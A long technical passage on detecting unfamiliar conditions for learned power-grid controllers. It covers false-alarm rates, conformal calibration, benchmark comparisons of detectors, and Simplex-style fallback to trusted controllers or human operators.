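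Two detectors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose detector A scores 90% of unfamiliar intervals above every normal one, and its scores for the other 10% are distributed like those of normal intervals. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.5, or 0.95. Detector B scores every unfamiliar interval above 95% of the normal ones but below the remaining 5%, so its AUROC is also 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, A catches 90% of the unfamiliar intervals and B catches none. B needs a false-alarm rate of 5% to catch them, which means about 14 false alarms a day for a controller that decides every five minutes.

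AUROC also does not measure how quickly a detector responds. A detector can score high by flagging the last hour of a fault even if the damage happened in the first minute.

### Most alarms are false

A controller that decides every five minutes makes 105,120 decisions a year. Suppose 20 of those intervals are truly unfamiliar and the detector catches 19 of them, with a false-alarm rate of 1% on the rest. The share of alarms that are true is

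19 / (19 + 0.01 · 105,100) = 19 / 1,070

or 1.8%. The operator gets about 1,050 false alarms a year, nearly three a day, from a detector that misses only 5% of what it should catch.

For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 5,500. At 1 in 10,000, the detector would raise 10 or 11 false alarms a year, and 64% of its alarms would be true if it still caught the same 19 intervals at the higher threshold.

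Counting separate events instead of intervals doesn't help much. The 20 unfamiliar intervals may all belong to one 100-minute storm. If they do, and false alarms come in runs of ten, the operator sees about 105 false episodes and one real one.

### A threshold from past scores

Conformal methods let engineers choose a false-alarm rate without assuming that scores follow a bell curve or any other shape. They need n scores from normal operation that played no part in fitting the detector. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this approach. With high scores meaning unfamiliar, the *conformal p-value* of a new score is

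p = (1 + number of past scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

and the detector raises an alarm if p is at most α, the chosen false-alarm rate.

The guarantee holds because, if the new interval is normal and the n + 1 scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among them. It is one of the k highest with probability k / (n + 1), and p is at most k / (n + 1) only in that case. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α. Tied scores only make p larger, so the bound still holds. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design that uses the same kind of p-value, also requires the score to come from a model trained independently of the calibration data. A detector usually gives its own training examples lower scores than other normal data, so calibrating on them would set the threshold too low.

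With n calibration scores, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (n + 1). A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 scores, or about 35 days of five-minute readings. With exactly 9,999, the detector raises an alarm only when a new score is higher than all of them, so one bad calibration record with an enormous score would disable it.

This guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, and a utility has only one. Bates and colleagues point out that the actual false-alarm rate for a given set follows a beta distribution. With independent scores, 9,999 calibration points and a target of 1 in 10,000, the probability that the true rate is more than double the target is

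(1 − 0.0002)^9,999 ≈ 0.135

With 99,999 points, almost a year of readings, this probability falls to about 0.5%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the rate is at or below the target can use the 3/n rule from testing. If they set the threshold at the highest score, the rule requires about 30,000 independent scores.

Bates and colleagues also give a correction that covers every threshold at once. With 1,000 calibration points and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046. With the correction, the detector misses more faults.

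Fisher's test, a standard way to combine many p-values into one verdict, assumes that they are independent, but these p-values all depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large data sets, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% when the test combines p-values from three times as many intervals as there are calibration points.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, by contrast, remains valid under this dependence. It limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, which was high in the base-rate example. An engineer sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most k · α / m, where α is the chosen limit, and flags the intervals with the first k values. For a day of 288 intervals and a 10% limit, an interval flagged alone needs a p-value of at most 1 in 2,880. The procedure needs the whole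 day's values, so it suits a review of the log better than a live alarm. Its proof also assumes that the normal intervals are independent.

### Why grid data break the guarantee

Grid scores aren't exchangeable, because their order matters. For example, the score at 13:55 is a good predictor of the score at 14:00. Prashant and colleagues calibrate their detector on consecutive steps of a run, so their scores aren't exchangeable either.

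When readings are correlated, a calibration set contains less information than its size suggests. If conditions change substantially only from one day to the next, 35 days of readings hold about 35 independent examples. They can support a false-alarm rate as low as about 1 in 36 days, not 1 in 10,000 intervals.

Seasons cause a different error, because a threshold set in spring may be wrong all summer, however many spring readings it was based on. Even a threshold calibrated on a whole year can fail. A false-alarm rate of 1% allows 3.65 days of alarms a year, and those days could all fall in a single heatwave. The false-alarm rate would still average 1% over the year, but the controller would be unavailable when the operator most wanted it.

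**Block calibration** uses longer periods instead of single readings. Engineers divide the record into days, keep the highest score from each, and compare today's scores with those daily maxima. If the days are exchangeable, 364 of them are enough to limit false alarms to at most one day in 365. Limiting them to one day in ten years would take 3,649 days of records, and the grid would change a great deal in that time. Because a heatwave lasts several days, weekly blocks are closer to independent than daily ones, but the same record contains only a seventh as many.

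**Sequential tests**, such as the cumulative sum, build up evidence over many intervals. One version works like a bet against normal operation. The stake starts at 1 and is multiplied after each interval by 0.5 / √p, where p is that interval's p-value. In normal conditions, p is spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so this factor averages 1, and the probability that the stake ever reaches 10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000, however long the test runs. If a fault produces p-values of about 0.01, each interval multiplies the stake by about 5, and the stake passes 10,000 after six intervals.

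The stake also shrinks during long normal periods, which would delay a later alarm. Engineers can reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the guarantee then weakens to an average of at least 10,000 intervals, or 35 days, between false alarms. The test also needs independent p-values, so each new score has to join the calibration set after its own test. The scores should also come from prediction errors with little remaining correlation.

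**A threshold for each season or network layout** prevents a low alarm rate in one period from offsetting a high rate in another. With a single threshold, a yearly rate of 1% could mean 4% in summer and none in the other seasons. But each threshold needs its own data. A layout that the operator uses for two weeks a year yields 4,032 readings a year, so collecting 9,999 takes two and a half years. The simplest rule for a layout with no calibration data is to treat it as unfamiliar.

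### How the choice of measure changes the ranking

OOD-RL-Bench, the test suite with the simulated spacecraft, shows how much a detector's rating depends on the measure used. Besides the faults in readings described earlier and the stuck engine command, Mittag and colleagues made the spacecraft's movements too large, either at every step, only when the main engine fired, or by a gradually growing factor.

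The table shows results averaged over all nine faults. The middle column gives the false-alarm rate at a threshold that catches 95% of abnormal moments. Each run continued for 334 steps after the fault began, and a detector that never raised an alarm was assigned a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM (prediction error) | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
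| Window features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density estimation | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

(Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly the present path moves away from similar past ones.)

PEDM has the best AUROC and the longest delay. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to its threshold, which they set at the highest score in a held-out set of normal data, while most of the other detectors used a high percentile. When all movements were too large, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 and an average delay of 297 steps, compared with 0.899 and 27 steps for the window features. An engineer choosing by AUROC would have picked PEDM, even though it raised its alarm near the end of the run.

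The delays aren't a fair comparison either, because the detectors ran at different false-alarm rates. A detector that raises an alarm at random in 1% of steps would have an average delay of just under 100 steps, shorter than seven of the eight detectors in the table. When movements were too large only while the main engine fired, the cumulative-sum detector was the fastest at 146 steps, but its AUROC of 0.47 was worse than guessing, so its alarms there were probably luck.

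A detector's score also depends on the severity of the disturbance. PEDM's AUROC was 0.61 when movements were 15% too large and 0.93 when they were 120% too large, so a tester can make a detector look good by choosing drastic faults. The type of disturbance can also reverse a ranking. PEDM leads this table, but it did little better than guessing on the correlated noise used by Nasvytis and colleagues.

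A false-alarm rate of 38% would mean 109 false alarms a day on the grid. The 38% is an average, and PEDM's rate ranged from under 1% on the easiest fault to 88% on the hardest. The results come from only one policy and one simulated task, so they are better evidence that the measures disagree than that any of these detectors would perform best on a grid.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

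A detector can recognise every unfamiliar condition correctly and still be poor at identifying danger. On a holiday with unusually low load, the readings may be unlike any in the data even though every line is far below its limit. Familiar conditions can also be dangerous. Policy A in the earlier training example blacked out the grid in every storm, although its training included storms. A detector fitted to the same data might classify the next storm as familiar and raise no alarm.

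In *Can you trust your Agent?*, Haider and colleagues measured how much the two can differ. They trained a policy to move a box with a simulated robot arm, and it succeeded in 99 of 100 runs. They then tested it in 100 runs under each of five changes: a bigger box, a box 20 times heavier, a sphere instead of a box, a box near the edge of the table, and a box that slid. A run counted as dangerous if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

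All 500 runs were unfamiliar, but only 198 were dangerous. With the box near the edge, 12 of 100 runs were dangerous. Success at the task is also a poor measure of safety. With the heavy box, the policy completed the task in 82 of 100 runs but dropped the box in 30, so at least 12 runs were both successful and dangerous.

Haider and colleagues tested three detectors: PEDM, a nearest-neighbour detector, and a neural network that predicts several steps ahead. The three were almost equally good at telling changed runs from unchanged ones, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90.

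The researchers then checked whether each alarm would have come in time. They replayed every dangerous run and froze the arm one step before the fall, then two, and so on, until they found the last step at which freezing prevented the fall. On average, the arm had to stop 10 to 20 steps before the fall, depending on the change. They set the thresholds so that 99% of normal validation data counted as familiar.

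By this measure, the detectors caught only 52% to 65% of dangerous events in time, averaged over the five changes. They also raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of cases that needed no intervention. The conditions in these cases were in fact unfamiliar, so calibration on normal data can't remove the alarms. A guarantee of a 1% false-alarm rate covers only normal conditions, not harmless unfamiliar ones.

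For the heavy box, PEDM and the nearest-neighbour detector had similar AUROCs (0.78 and 0.76), but PEDM gave a timely alarm in 43% of cases and the nearest-neighbour detector in 10%. The difference makes physical sense because the box's weight doesn't affect any reading until the arm lifts it. For the sliding box, PEDM's AUROC was 0.98, but it detected only 29% of the 68 dangerous events in time. Freezing the arm could have prevented only 27 of them, so even a perfect detector would have needed a better fallback to prevent the rest.

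An alarm score that predicts consequences should separate harmless novelty from danger better than one that measures distance from familiar conditions. Zhang's ensemble provides some evidence for this, since its score tracked lost reward in a simulated local grid. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang et al., 2026) applies a similar idea during training, using a method that predicts where unfamiliar actions would lead, suppresses the risky ones and encourages those with high potential. But predictions are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, so a forecast of no harm deserves less trust there.

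### Failures avoided and service lost

Since neither AUROC nor the false-alarm rate measures safety, engineers should judge the detector, threshold and fallback controller together. One way is to estimate the yearly value

V = A · C − L · c

where A is the number of failures the combination avoids, minus any that the handovers cause, and C is the cost of one failure. L is the number of hours under the fallback controller, and c is the extra cost of each such hour, for example because the fallback uses more expensive power plants.

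Suppose, using invented numbers, that detector A avoids 0.5 failures a year and raises 1,050 false alarms, while detector B avoids 0.4 failures and raises 10 false alarms. Each false alarm hands control to the fallback for half an hour, at an extra cost of 1,000 euros per hour. The cost of running the fallback after true alarms is negligible. If a failure costs 1 million euros, A loses 25,000 euros a year and B saves 395,000. If a failure costs 10 million, A saves about 4.5 million and B about 4.0 million. A is the better choice when a failure costs more than 5.2 million euros. People who disagree about a threshold may therefore mostly disagree about what a blackout costs.

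The formula overrates A if a person has to respond to its alarms. An operator who has seen 1,000 false alarms is likely to react slowly to the next one, so A would avoid fewer failures than it does in simulation.

To estimate A and L, engineers can replay the same scenarios with the learned controller alone, with the fallback alone, and with the detector switching between them. The detector is useful only if switching performs better than either one alone. It should also perform better than switching at random for the same total time under the fallback, because a detector that raises alarms constantly will avoid many failures without detecting anything.

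The detection delay plus the time for the handover must also be shorter than the time until harm is unavoidable. The final collapse in the Iberian blackout took 24 seconds, so a detector that checks the grid every five minutes would most likely have run no check in that time.

### No detector works against everything

Conformal calibration can't limit missed detections, because these depend on what the unfamiliar conditions look like, and the engineer has no examples of them. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that no algorithm can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar data, whether performance is measured by error rate or AUROC. One reason is that a fault can produce the same readings as normal operation, in which case nothing in the readings can reveal it. The paper also proves impossibility results for cases without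 this overlap.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) strengthens the result. It shows that no method works for every pair of normal and unfamiliar data distributions, even if the two never overlap, no matter how much normal data the learner collects. This is because any finite set of examples leaves gaps. On the line that carries 100 megawatts north by day and south by night, a flow of zero may mean that the line has tripped, or it may come from an ordinary evening missing from the record. The detector has the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them.

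They also prove that, for any learning method, there are cases where the expected error rate is at least about α(1 − α), where α is now the share of unfamiliar inputs. If that share is 1%, the bound is 0.99%, while a detector that never raises an alarm has an error rate of 1%. So when unfamiliar conditions are rare, no learning method can do much better in the worst case than a detector that never raises an alarm.

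The worst case includes faults that no real grid would produce, and a guarantee becomes possible if engineers can rule some of them out. Garov and Chaudhuri's simplest assumption is that every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance τ from all normal ones. If that holds, a detector that accepts any reading within τ of a stored normal example and flags everything else never misses an unfamiliar input. Its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill the normal region.

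If the normal region also has a known maximum size, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples are enough, but the number may be impractically large. If τ is a tenth of each reading's range, covering two readings takes on the order of 100 examples, and covering eight takes on the order of 100 million.

Other assumptions can replace the distance τ. If normal and unfamiliar data don't overlap and the density of normal data changes at no more than a known rate, a detector can accept the regions where that density is clearly high. Another option is to assume that the normal region is convex, meaning that any point between two normal points is also normal, and that normal data don't concentrate on its boundary. Convexity fails in the example because the tripped line's zero flow lies between the line's two usual flows, so a detector that relied on convexity would accept the tripped line.

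To use the distance rule, an engineer has to argue from physics that every fault that matters moves some reading by at least τ. That may be possible for the loss of a large power plant, but not for low inertia before a disturbance, when the readings can be identical to normal ones, making the distance zero. An additional measurement, such as an estimate of inertia, can solve this problem, but more data or a better algorithm can't.

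## Falling back to a trusted controller or to the operator

An alarm protects the grid only if a trusted controller or a person can take over in time to prevent harm. How early the handover must begin depends on which of them takes over and how fast they can act.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for such a takeover is the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha described in a 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

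The learned controller normally runs the system. A *fallback controller*, simple enough for engineers to verify, can take over from it. A *decision module* monitors the state of the system and the learned controller's proposed actions, and determines which controller acts. As Zheng and colleagues point out, the fallback doesn't have to do everything the learned controller does. In a grid, the learned controller might minimise costs over a whole day, while the fallback only keeps voltages and line loadings within their limits.

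*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex design to a small local grid run by a neural network. It uses barrier functions to prove that the fallback is safe and to derive the switching condition automatically. In a real-time power system simulator, the design kept the microgrid safe even when an attacker interfered with the neural network.

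Some good fallback controllers are too complicated to verify in advance, including those that solve an optimisation problem at every step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In a demonstration on groups of F-16 aircraft, neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions. However, each check takes time and needs a reliable model of the system.

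The fallback also has to keep working when something disables the learned controller. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, run the neural network and the safety functions in two isolated parts of one computer, which protects the safety functions from a cyberattack on the neural network's software. The fallback can take over when the neural network's output arrives too late. Isolation doesn't help if both controllers rely on the same stuck meter, so a fallback for faulty sensing needs its own instruments or has to work without the suspect reading.

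### Switching while recovery is still possible

The fallback can't rescue the grid from every state. Its *recoverable region* contains the states from which it can restore normal operation without breaking a limit on the way. The takeover has to satisfy

T_detect + T_solve + T_act ≤ T_leave

where the terms on the left are the times needed to raise the alarm, calculate new commands and carry them out, and T_leave is the time until the grid breaks a limit if nothing changes.

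Suppose a line is at 90% of its limit and its loading is rising by 2 percentage points a minute. It will reach the limit in 5 minutes. If detection takes 2 minutes, solving for new generator outputs takes 1, and the generators need 3 to reach them, the takeover takes 6 minutes, which is one minute too long. The loading rises by 12 points in that time, so the process has to start when the line is at or below 88%. If it starts at 88%, the alarm comes at 92%, the new commands go out at 94%, and the generators finish just as the line reaches its limit. This estimate is slightly cautious, because the loading would rise more slowly once the generators began to move.

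A fixed threshold of 88% would be too high if the loading rose by 3 points a minute, because the process would have to start at 82%. It would be lower than necessary if the loading rose by half a point a minute, which would leave 24 minutes. The decision module can instead use the fastest plausible rise to estimate the time left at every check, and compare that with the 6 minutes the process needs.

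Sudden failures leave no such time, so the decision module must also check that the grid satisfies the N-1 rule before letting the learned controller act.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) lets a delivery robot's learned controller act only if a one-step prediction shows that its command would leave the robot within the region from which the fallback can recover. A follow-up, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), tested how well this works when the model is imperfect. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers reversed the main controller's steering.

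In 4,000 simulated runs with the same equations as the proof, looking one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough to keep the robot within the limit, and it never strayed more than 0.98 metres. With the same check, the real robot strayed by up to 11.4 metres. Looking ten steps ahead kept it within the limit in seven of nine test settings. Only looking 15 steps ahead worked in all nine, with a largest deviation of 0.68 metres.

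The model left out effects such as wheel slip, which delayed the real recovery. Similarly, a grid's generators may respond more slowly than their data sheets state. If they need 4 minutes instead of 3 in the line example, the takeover has to start at 86%. Engineers can't find this extra margin from the model alone, so they have to time real takeovers.

The robot also had two fallback controllers, a slow one that could recover from a wider range of positions and a fast one that got back to the path sooner. In simulation, using both let the main controller stray an average of 0.44 metres before the takeover, compared with 0.41 or 0.39 metres for either alone. But on the real robot with a ten-step horizon, only the combination broke the limit, which happened during switches to the fast controller mid-recovery. A grid could similarly use a quick local rule first and a slower optimiser afterwards,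 but engineers would have to test the second handover as carefully as the first.

### Giving control back

According to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019), the fallback in a traditional Simplex system keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is safe, but a single false alarm removes the learned controller for good. The paper adds a way to return control to the neural network and retrain it after it has proposed an unsafe action.

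Switching back too soon can be dangerous even if each controller is stable on its own. Suppose that, under either controller, a deviation from normal operation may grow at first but is at most κ · ρⁿ times its original size after n steps. If κ is 3 and ρ is 0.8, a deviation can be up to 1.92 times its original size after two steps. If the system switches every two steps, this limit is multiplied by 1.92 each time and reaches about 680 times the original size after ten switches.

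A *dwell time* prevents this by making the system keep each controller for at least τ steps. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives the condition

τ > log κ / log(1/ρ)

which is 4.9 steps in this example. With a dwell time of five steps, each switch multiplies the limit by 0.98 at most, so the deviation can't build up.

That method applies the dwell time to every switch. In a Simplex system it should apply only to switching back to the learned controller, because requiring the learned controller to run for a minimum time could block an emergency takeover. The 2025 robot controller, for example, can switch to the fallback at any step but has to wait before switching back. The formula also needs values of κ and ρ for both controllers, and a learned controller may have none in unfamiliar conditions because it may be unstable. The system therefore has to wait until conditions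 are familiar again before switching back, even if the dwell time has passed.

*Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies a system that switches between several modes, much as a grid switches between layouts. When the system enters a new mode, the method checks whether it has enough data to certify the learned controller there. If not, it uses a fallback controller known to be stable. It then calculates how long the system must stay in that mode before the next change. An operator could schedule planned maintenance around that waiting time, but a lightning strike could force a change before it ends.

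*Hysteresis* replaces the fixed dwell time with a stricter condition for returning control. For example, the fallback might take over when a line reaches 88% and give control back only below 75%. Jäger and colleagues use this approach in their 2026 controller because they consider fixed dwell times too cautious. Their robot has to enter a small region where recovery is certain before the main controller resumes. Making that region 10% or 20% smaller had no systematic effect on performance.

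Engineers can combine the two methods and also cap the number of returns, so that after the third takeover in a day the fallback keeps control until a person finds the cause. Gradually mixing the two controllers' commands also avoids abrupt changes, but if one controller orders a battery to charge and the other orders it to discharge, the commands can cancel out and leave the battery idle.

If the safety layer takes over less often, it also has to hand control back less often. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), when the learned component makes an unsafe proposal, the safety layer sends it the violated limits and gives it one chance to propose something else. If the second proposal also fails the check, the safety layer's own action takes effect. On a grid, the time for the second attempt would count towards the 6 minutes.

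### An optimiser as the fallback

Zhang tests the whole process, from detection to fallback, on a simulated local grid. One neural network, the *actor*, chooses the settings of generators, batteries, capacitor banks and a transformer. His detector is an ensemble of *critics*, which predict the total future reward, including penalties for breaking grid limits.

Each critic predicts the quantiles of this total. The 10% quantile, for instance, is the value that the total falls below one time in ten. For this quantile, training penalizes an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate, which moves the prediction toward the correct value. The critics also use dropout, so each can produce several different predictions for the same action.

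If Q_b(u) is the value that prediction b gives for quantile u, and Q̄(u) is the average over all B predictions, the epistemic score is

EU = (1/B) · Σ ∫ (Q_b(u) − Q̄(u))² du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Suppose two predictions agree that the median total is −20 and the 90% quantile is −10, but one puts the 10% quantile at −30 and the other at −70. Averaged over these three quantiles, the score is 133. All of it comes from disagreement about how badly the action could turn out.

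To set the threshold, Zhang collects simulated states in which the learned controller does much worse than a reference controller. He then chooses the *missed-detection tolerance* ε, the share of these harmful states that may score below the threshold. With 200 harmful states and a tolerance of 0.10, the threshold is roughly the 20th-lowest score.

Unlike a conformal threshold, Zhang's rule limits missed detections but not false alarms. That limit applies only to harmful conditions similar to those in the calibration set, which Zhang built from artificial changes to the daily profiles, such as load surges, losses of solar output and price spikes.

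When the score reaches the threshold, an optimiser takes over for that step. It searches for the cheapest settings within the grid's limits, using simplified power flow equations and accounting for equipment with discrete settings, such as transformer taps.

On the 907-node grid from Zhang's detection tests, the actor has to choose 286 settings at once. With a tolerance of 0.10, the optimiser took over in 75.8% of the held-out one-day episodes. This removed 94.0% of the excess constraint cost in critical states (the penalty for grid violations beyond the reference controller's) and 90.7% of the lost reward. With a tolerance of 0.20, the optimiser took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess constraint cost.

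The detector clearly helped. If the optimiser eliminates the excess cost wherever it takes over, handing it 75.8% of episodes at random would leave about 24% of that cost, compared with 6% when they are chosen by score. But the controller stayed in charge on only about one day in four. The share of days handed over should be lower in ordinary conditions, because the held-out episodes contained unfamiliar ones, but Zhang doesn't report it at these thresholds. In a separate detection test, a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar episodes also flagged 5.8% of ordinary ones with 11 critics and 7.8% with five, or 21 to 28 ordinary days a year.

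Zhang also ranked unfamiliar episodes by score and gave a growing share of them to the optimiser, starting with the highest scores. The risk of very high constraint costs fell steadily as the share grew. On a second grid, a 20-kilovolt network with two substations, the score rose under every unfamiliar condition. It rose only slightly for mild changes, but strongly for noisy readings and real load data from London. The more an attacker falsified the readings, the higher the score generally rose.

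The score also helped in training, where Zhang used it to steer the actor towards unfamiliar actions. His controller ended with a higher reward and lower constraint cost than six other learning methods. Doubling the weight on voltage violations halved them but increased line and transformer overloads by about 60%, though the results varied widely between runs.

None of the unfamiliar conditions changed the grid's layout or the way its equipment responds, so the study doesn't test the chain against an outage or a loss of inertia. It also doesn't report how long the optimiser takes to find a solution. The switching rule sets no minimum time between switches, so control could pass back and forth every hour if the score hovers around the threshold.

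The optimiser plans for only one hour at a time. Energy already stored in a battery costs nothing in that hour, so the optimiser will tend to use it straight away and may leave the battery empty for the evening peak. A utility could avoid this by assigning a value to stored energy in the optimiser's calculation. False readings are harder to deal with because they may reach the optimiser too. Even if the detector correctly rejects the learned controller's action, the optimiser could then choose settings that are wrong for the actual grid.

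### A shield that checks every action

A *safety shield* simulates each proposed action before it takes effect and blocks any that would break a limit. It doesn't need to measure how familiar the situation is. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, Gitesh Malik tests one on Grid2Op grids in runs of at most 200 steps.

The shield simulates the policy's action one step ahead and blocks it if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. The main text describes a search for the most similar safe action, but according to the appendix, the shield replaces a blocked action with "do nothing". The policy can only do nothing or disconnect a single line.

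Malik compares four variants: a single policy, a shield alone, a two-level design alone, and both together. In the two-level design, one part proposes a general change to the network and another carries it out. The paper describes the shield-only variant once as a trained policy and elsewhere as random actions, so that variant's results are hard to interpret.

All policies were trained on the grid with 14 substations. The normal results are averages over 30 runs, and the outage results are averages over 20. Peak loading is the highest line loading in each run, as a share of the limit, averaged across runs.

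| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Peak loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Single policy | 164.3 | 92% | Not given |
| | Single policy with shield | 187.6 | 89% | Not given |
| | "Random Safe" | 102.1 | 96% | Not given |
| Forced line outage | Single policy | 50.4 | 121% | 0 |
| | Single policy with shield | 158.0 | 114% | 23.6 |
| | Two levels with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
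| Larger grid, no retraining | Single policy | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Shield only | 200 | 91% | 18.8 |
| | Two levels, no shield | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two levels with shield | 200 | 87% | 12.4 |

After a line outage, the shield tripled the single policy's survival time. The two-level design did better still, but its shield intervened only five times, or about once every four runs. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from the two-level design or some other factor. The comparison can't separate these because Malik reports no outage results for two levels without a shield. A stricter filter gave similar results, with a peak loading of 83% and no vetoes.

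On another unfamiliar grid, which the paper doesn't name, the two-level controller survived 190.2 steps on average with a peak loading of 84%. On the larger grid, every variant survived all 200 steps, and the single policy without a shield had almost the same peak loading as the full system. These results contradict the paper's statement that such policies failed there, and they provide no evidence that either the shield or the two-level design was necessary.

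### Does the shield make training irrelevant?

The paper claims that its shield enforces safety "independent of policy quality or training distribution". This is partly right, because the shield calculates the effect of an action from the grid's equations. The calculation still works under an unusual load or a new layout, as long as the simulator has the correct data. If a policy had learned the wrong split of power between two parallel lines, the shield would catch the mistake after an outage.

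However, safety still depended on the quality of the policy, even with a shield. With a shield and a single policy, peak loading after an outage averaged 114%, well above the limit the shield was supposed to enforce. Under normal conditions, the "Random Safe" controller, which presumably took random actions behind the same shield, survived only about half of the 200 steps.

A shield can fail in this way because it works only if a safe action exists. If an outage has already overloaded a line and no permitted action can relieve it, vetoing everything leaves the overload in place. In Malik's experiments, the shield replaced vetoed actions with doing nothing, even when doing nothing was unsafe. Bansal and colleagues say that their own design requires the system to start in a state with a safe action, and that this action must lead to another such state. A grid operator would have to show that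 this also holds after an outage.

Looking only one step ahead can also let the grid reach a state where an overload can no longer be prevented. For example, the line at 88% discussed earlier rises by 2 points a minute. After one five-minute step it will be at 98%, which the shield allows. Only one minute then remains, but solving and ramping take four minutes, so the line will exceed its limit even though every action passed the check.

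The shield also depends on an accurate simulator. In these experiments, the same simulator predicted each action's effect and represented the grid, so they did not test how the shield performs when its model is wrong. On a real grid, a wrongly recorded switch position or a stuck meter can make a dangerous action look safe. Line loading is also the only limit in the veto rule, so the shield does not check voltage.

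Finally, these results come from few runs. Twenty runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. Malik says he used five runs unless he gives another number, and this seems to include the comparison on the larger grid. Five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45% at the same confidence level.

The work is an unreviewed preprint and contains mistakes. It describes the larger grid as having 59 lines in one place and 118 nodes in another, although connecting 118 nodes takes at least 117 lines. It also still contains a note about replacing its figures with images from a draft. A shield is a sensible addition to a learned controller, but these experiments are weak evidence for how much it helps.

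### A grid has no off switch

Many machines can simply stop when their controller fails. Bansal and colleagues' design has a predecessor for self-driving cars whose only override is a full stop. Stopping a grid would cut off its customers, which is usually the harm the fallback is meant to prevent. Engineers therefore need a fallback that keeps the power flowing, and each option works only for some problems.

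The simplest fallback is to freeze the last settings. This works for a network layout that was safe a moment ago, because it will probably stay safe for a while. It works badly for anything that has to follow demand. If load is rising by 50 megawatts a minute, frozen generators are 500 megawatts short after ten minutes, and reserves have to make up the difference. A battery can keep charging only until it is full, which takes two hours if it starts at 60% and charges at 20% of its capacity per hour. The last command may also have caused the alarm, in which case freezing it would preserve the mistake.

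Reverting to fixed rules keeps the grid responding to changes. Droop control, for example, can work from the local voltage alone, without a central computer or a communication link. But fixed rules also depend on assumptions. If inertia has halved, the frequency controller from the earlier example is no longer a safe fallback. Many Spanish plants also followed a simple rule, a fixed power factor, which didn't help when the voltage rose.

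Disconnecting some customers can protect the rest. If the grid suddenly loses 1 gigawatt of generation, disconnecting 1 gigawatt of load restores the balance. This has to happen within seconds, so automatic relays do it without waiting for the control room. Operators can also disconnect customers in advance, as PJM did in the 2022 windstorm. But disconnection is already a failure for the people who lose power, and it can't stop an overvoltage cascade like the Iberian one.

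The safest response depends on what has gone wrong, which may be unclear when conditions are unfamiliar. A utility can prepare by assigning a fallback to each kind of alarm. For example, the controller might switch to rules that don't use a suspect meter, or issue smaller and slower commands when its dynamics model is suspect. For an alarm with no known cause, the utility could freeze the network layout and let local rules control generation and voltage until someone has investigated. Each fallback needs its own tests, including in conditions it handles badly.

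### Handing over to an operator

Official advice on AI often includes having a person who can intervene, but that person needs time. Suppose an operator takes 1 minute to notice an alarm, 4 to understand the situation and 3 to check a remedy in a simulator, and the generators then take 3 minutes to respond. With the 2 minutes for detection, the total is 13 minutes. For the line whose loading rises by 2 percentage points a minute, the process would have to start when loading reaches 74%, compared with 88% for the automatic fallback.

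A person can't be the first fallback when events move too fast for them to respond, as in the final collapse in the Iberian blackout. It is better for an automatic fallback to hold the grid steady until the operator can take over.

Operators also lose practice as a controller does more of the work. If a learned controller hands control to operators ten times a year and six crews share the shifts, each crew handles fewer than two handovers a year on average, and each handover may be different. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation removes the routine work that keeps people skilled and leaves them with the hardest situations.

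In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected, as designed, when the readings disagreed. The crew had not trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. A grid controller that hands over because of bad readings would put its operators in a similar position, with suspect instruments and little time.

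Frequent false alarms slow an operator's response, and real alarms tend to come when operators are busiest. In a severe storm, for example, staff already dealing with many outages would also have to respond to a warning that a controller's readings may be unreliable.

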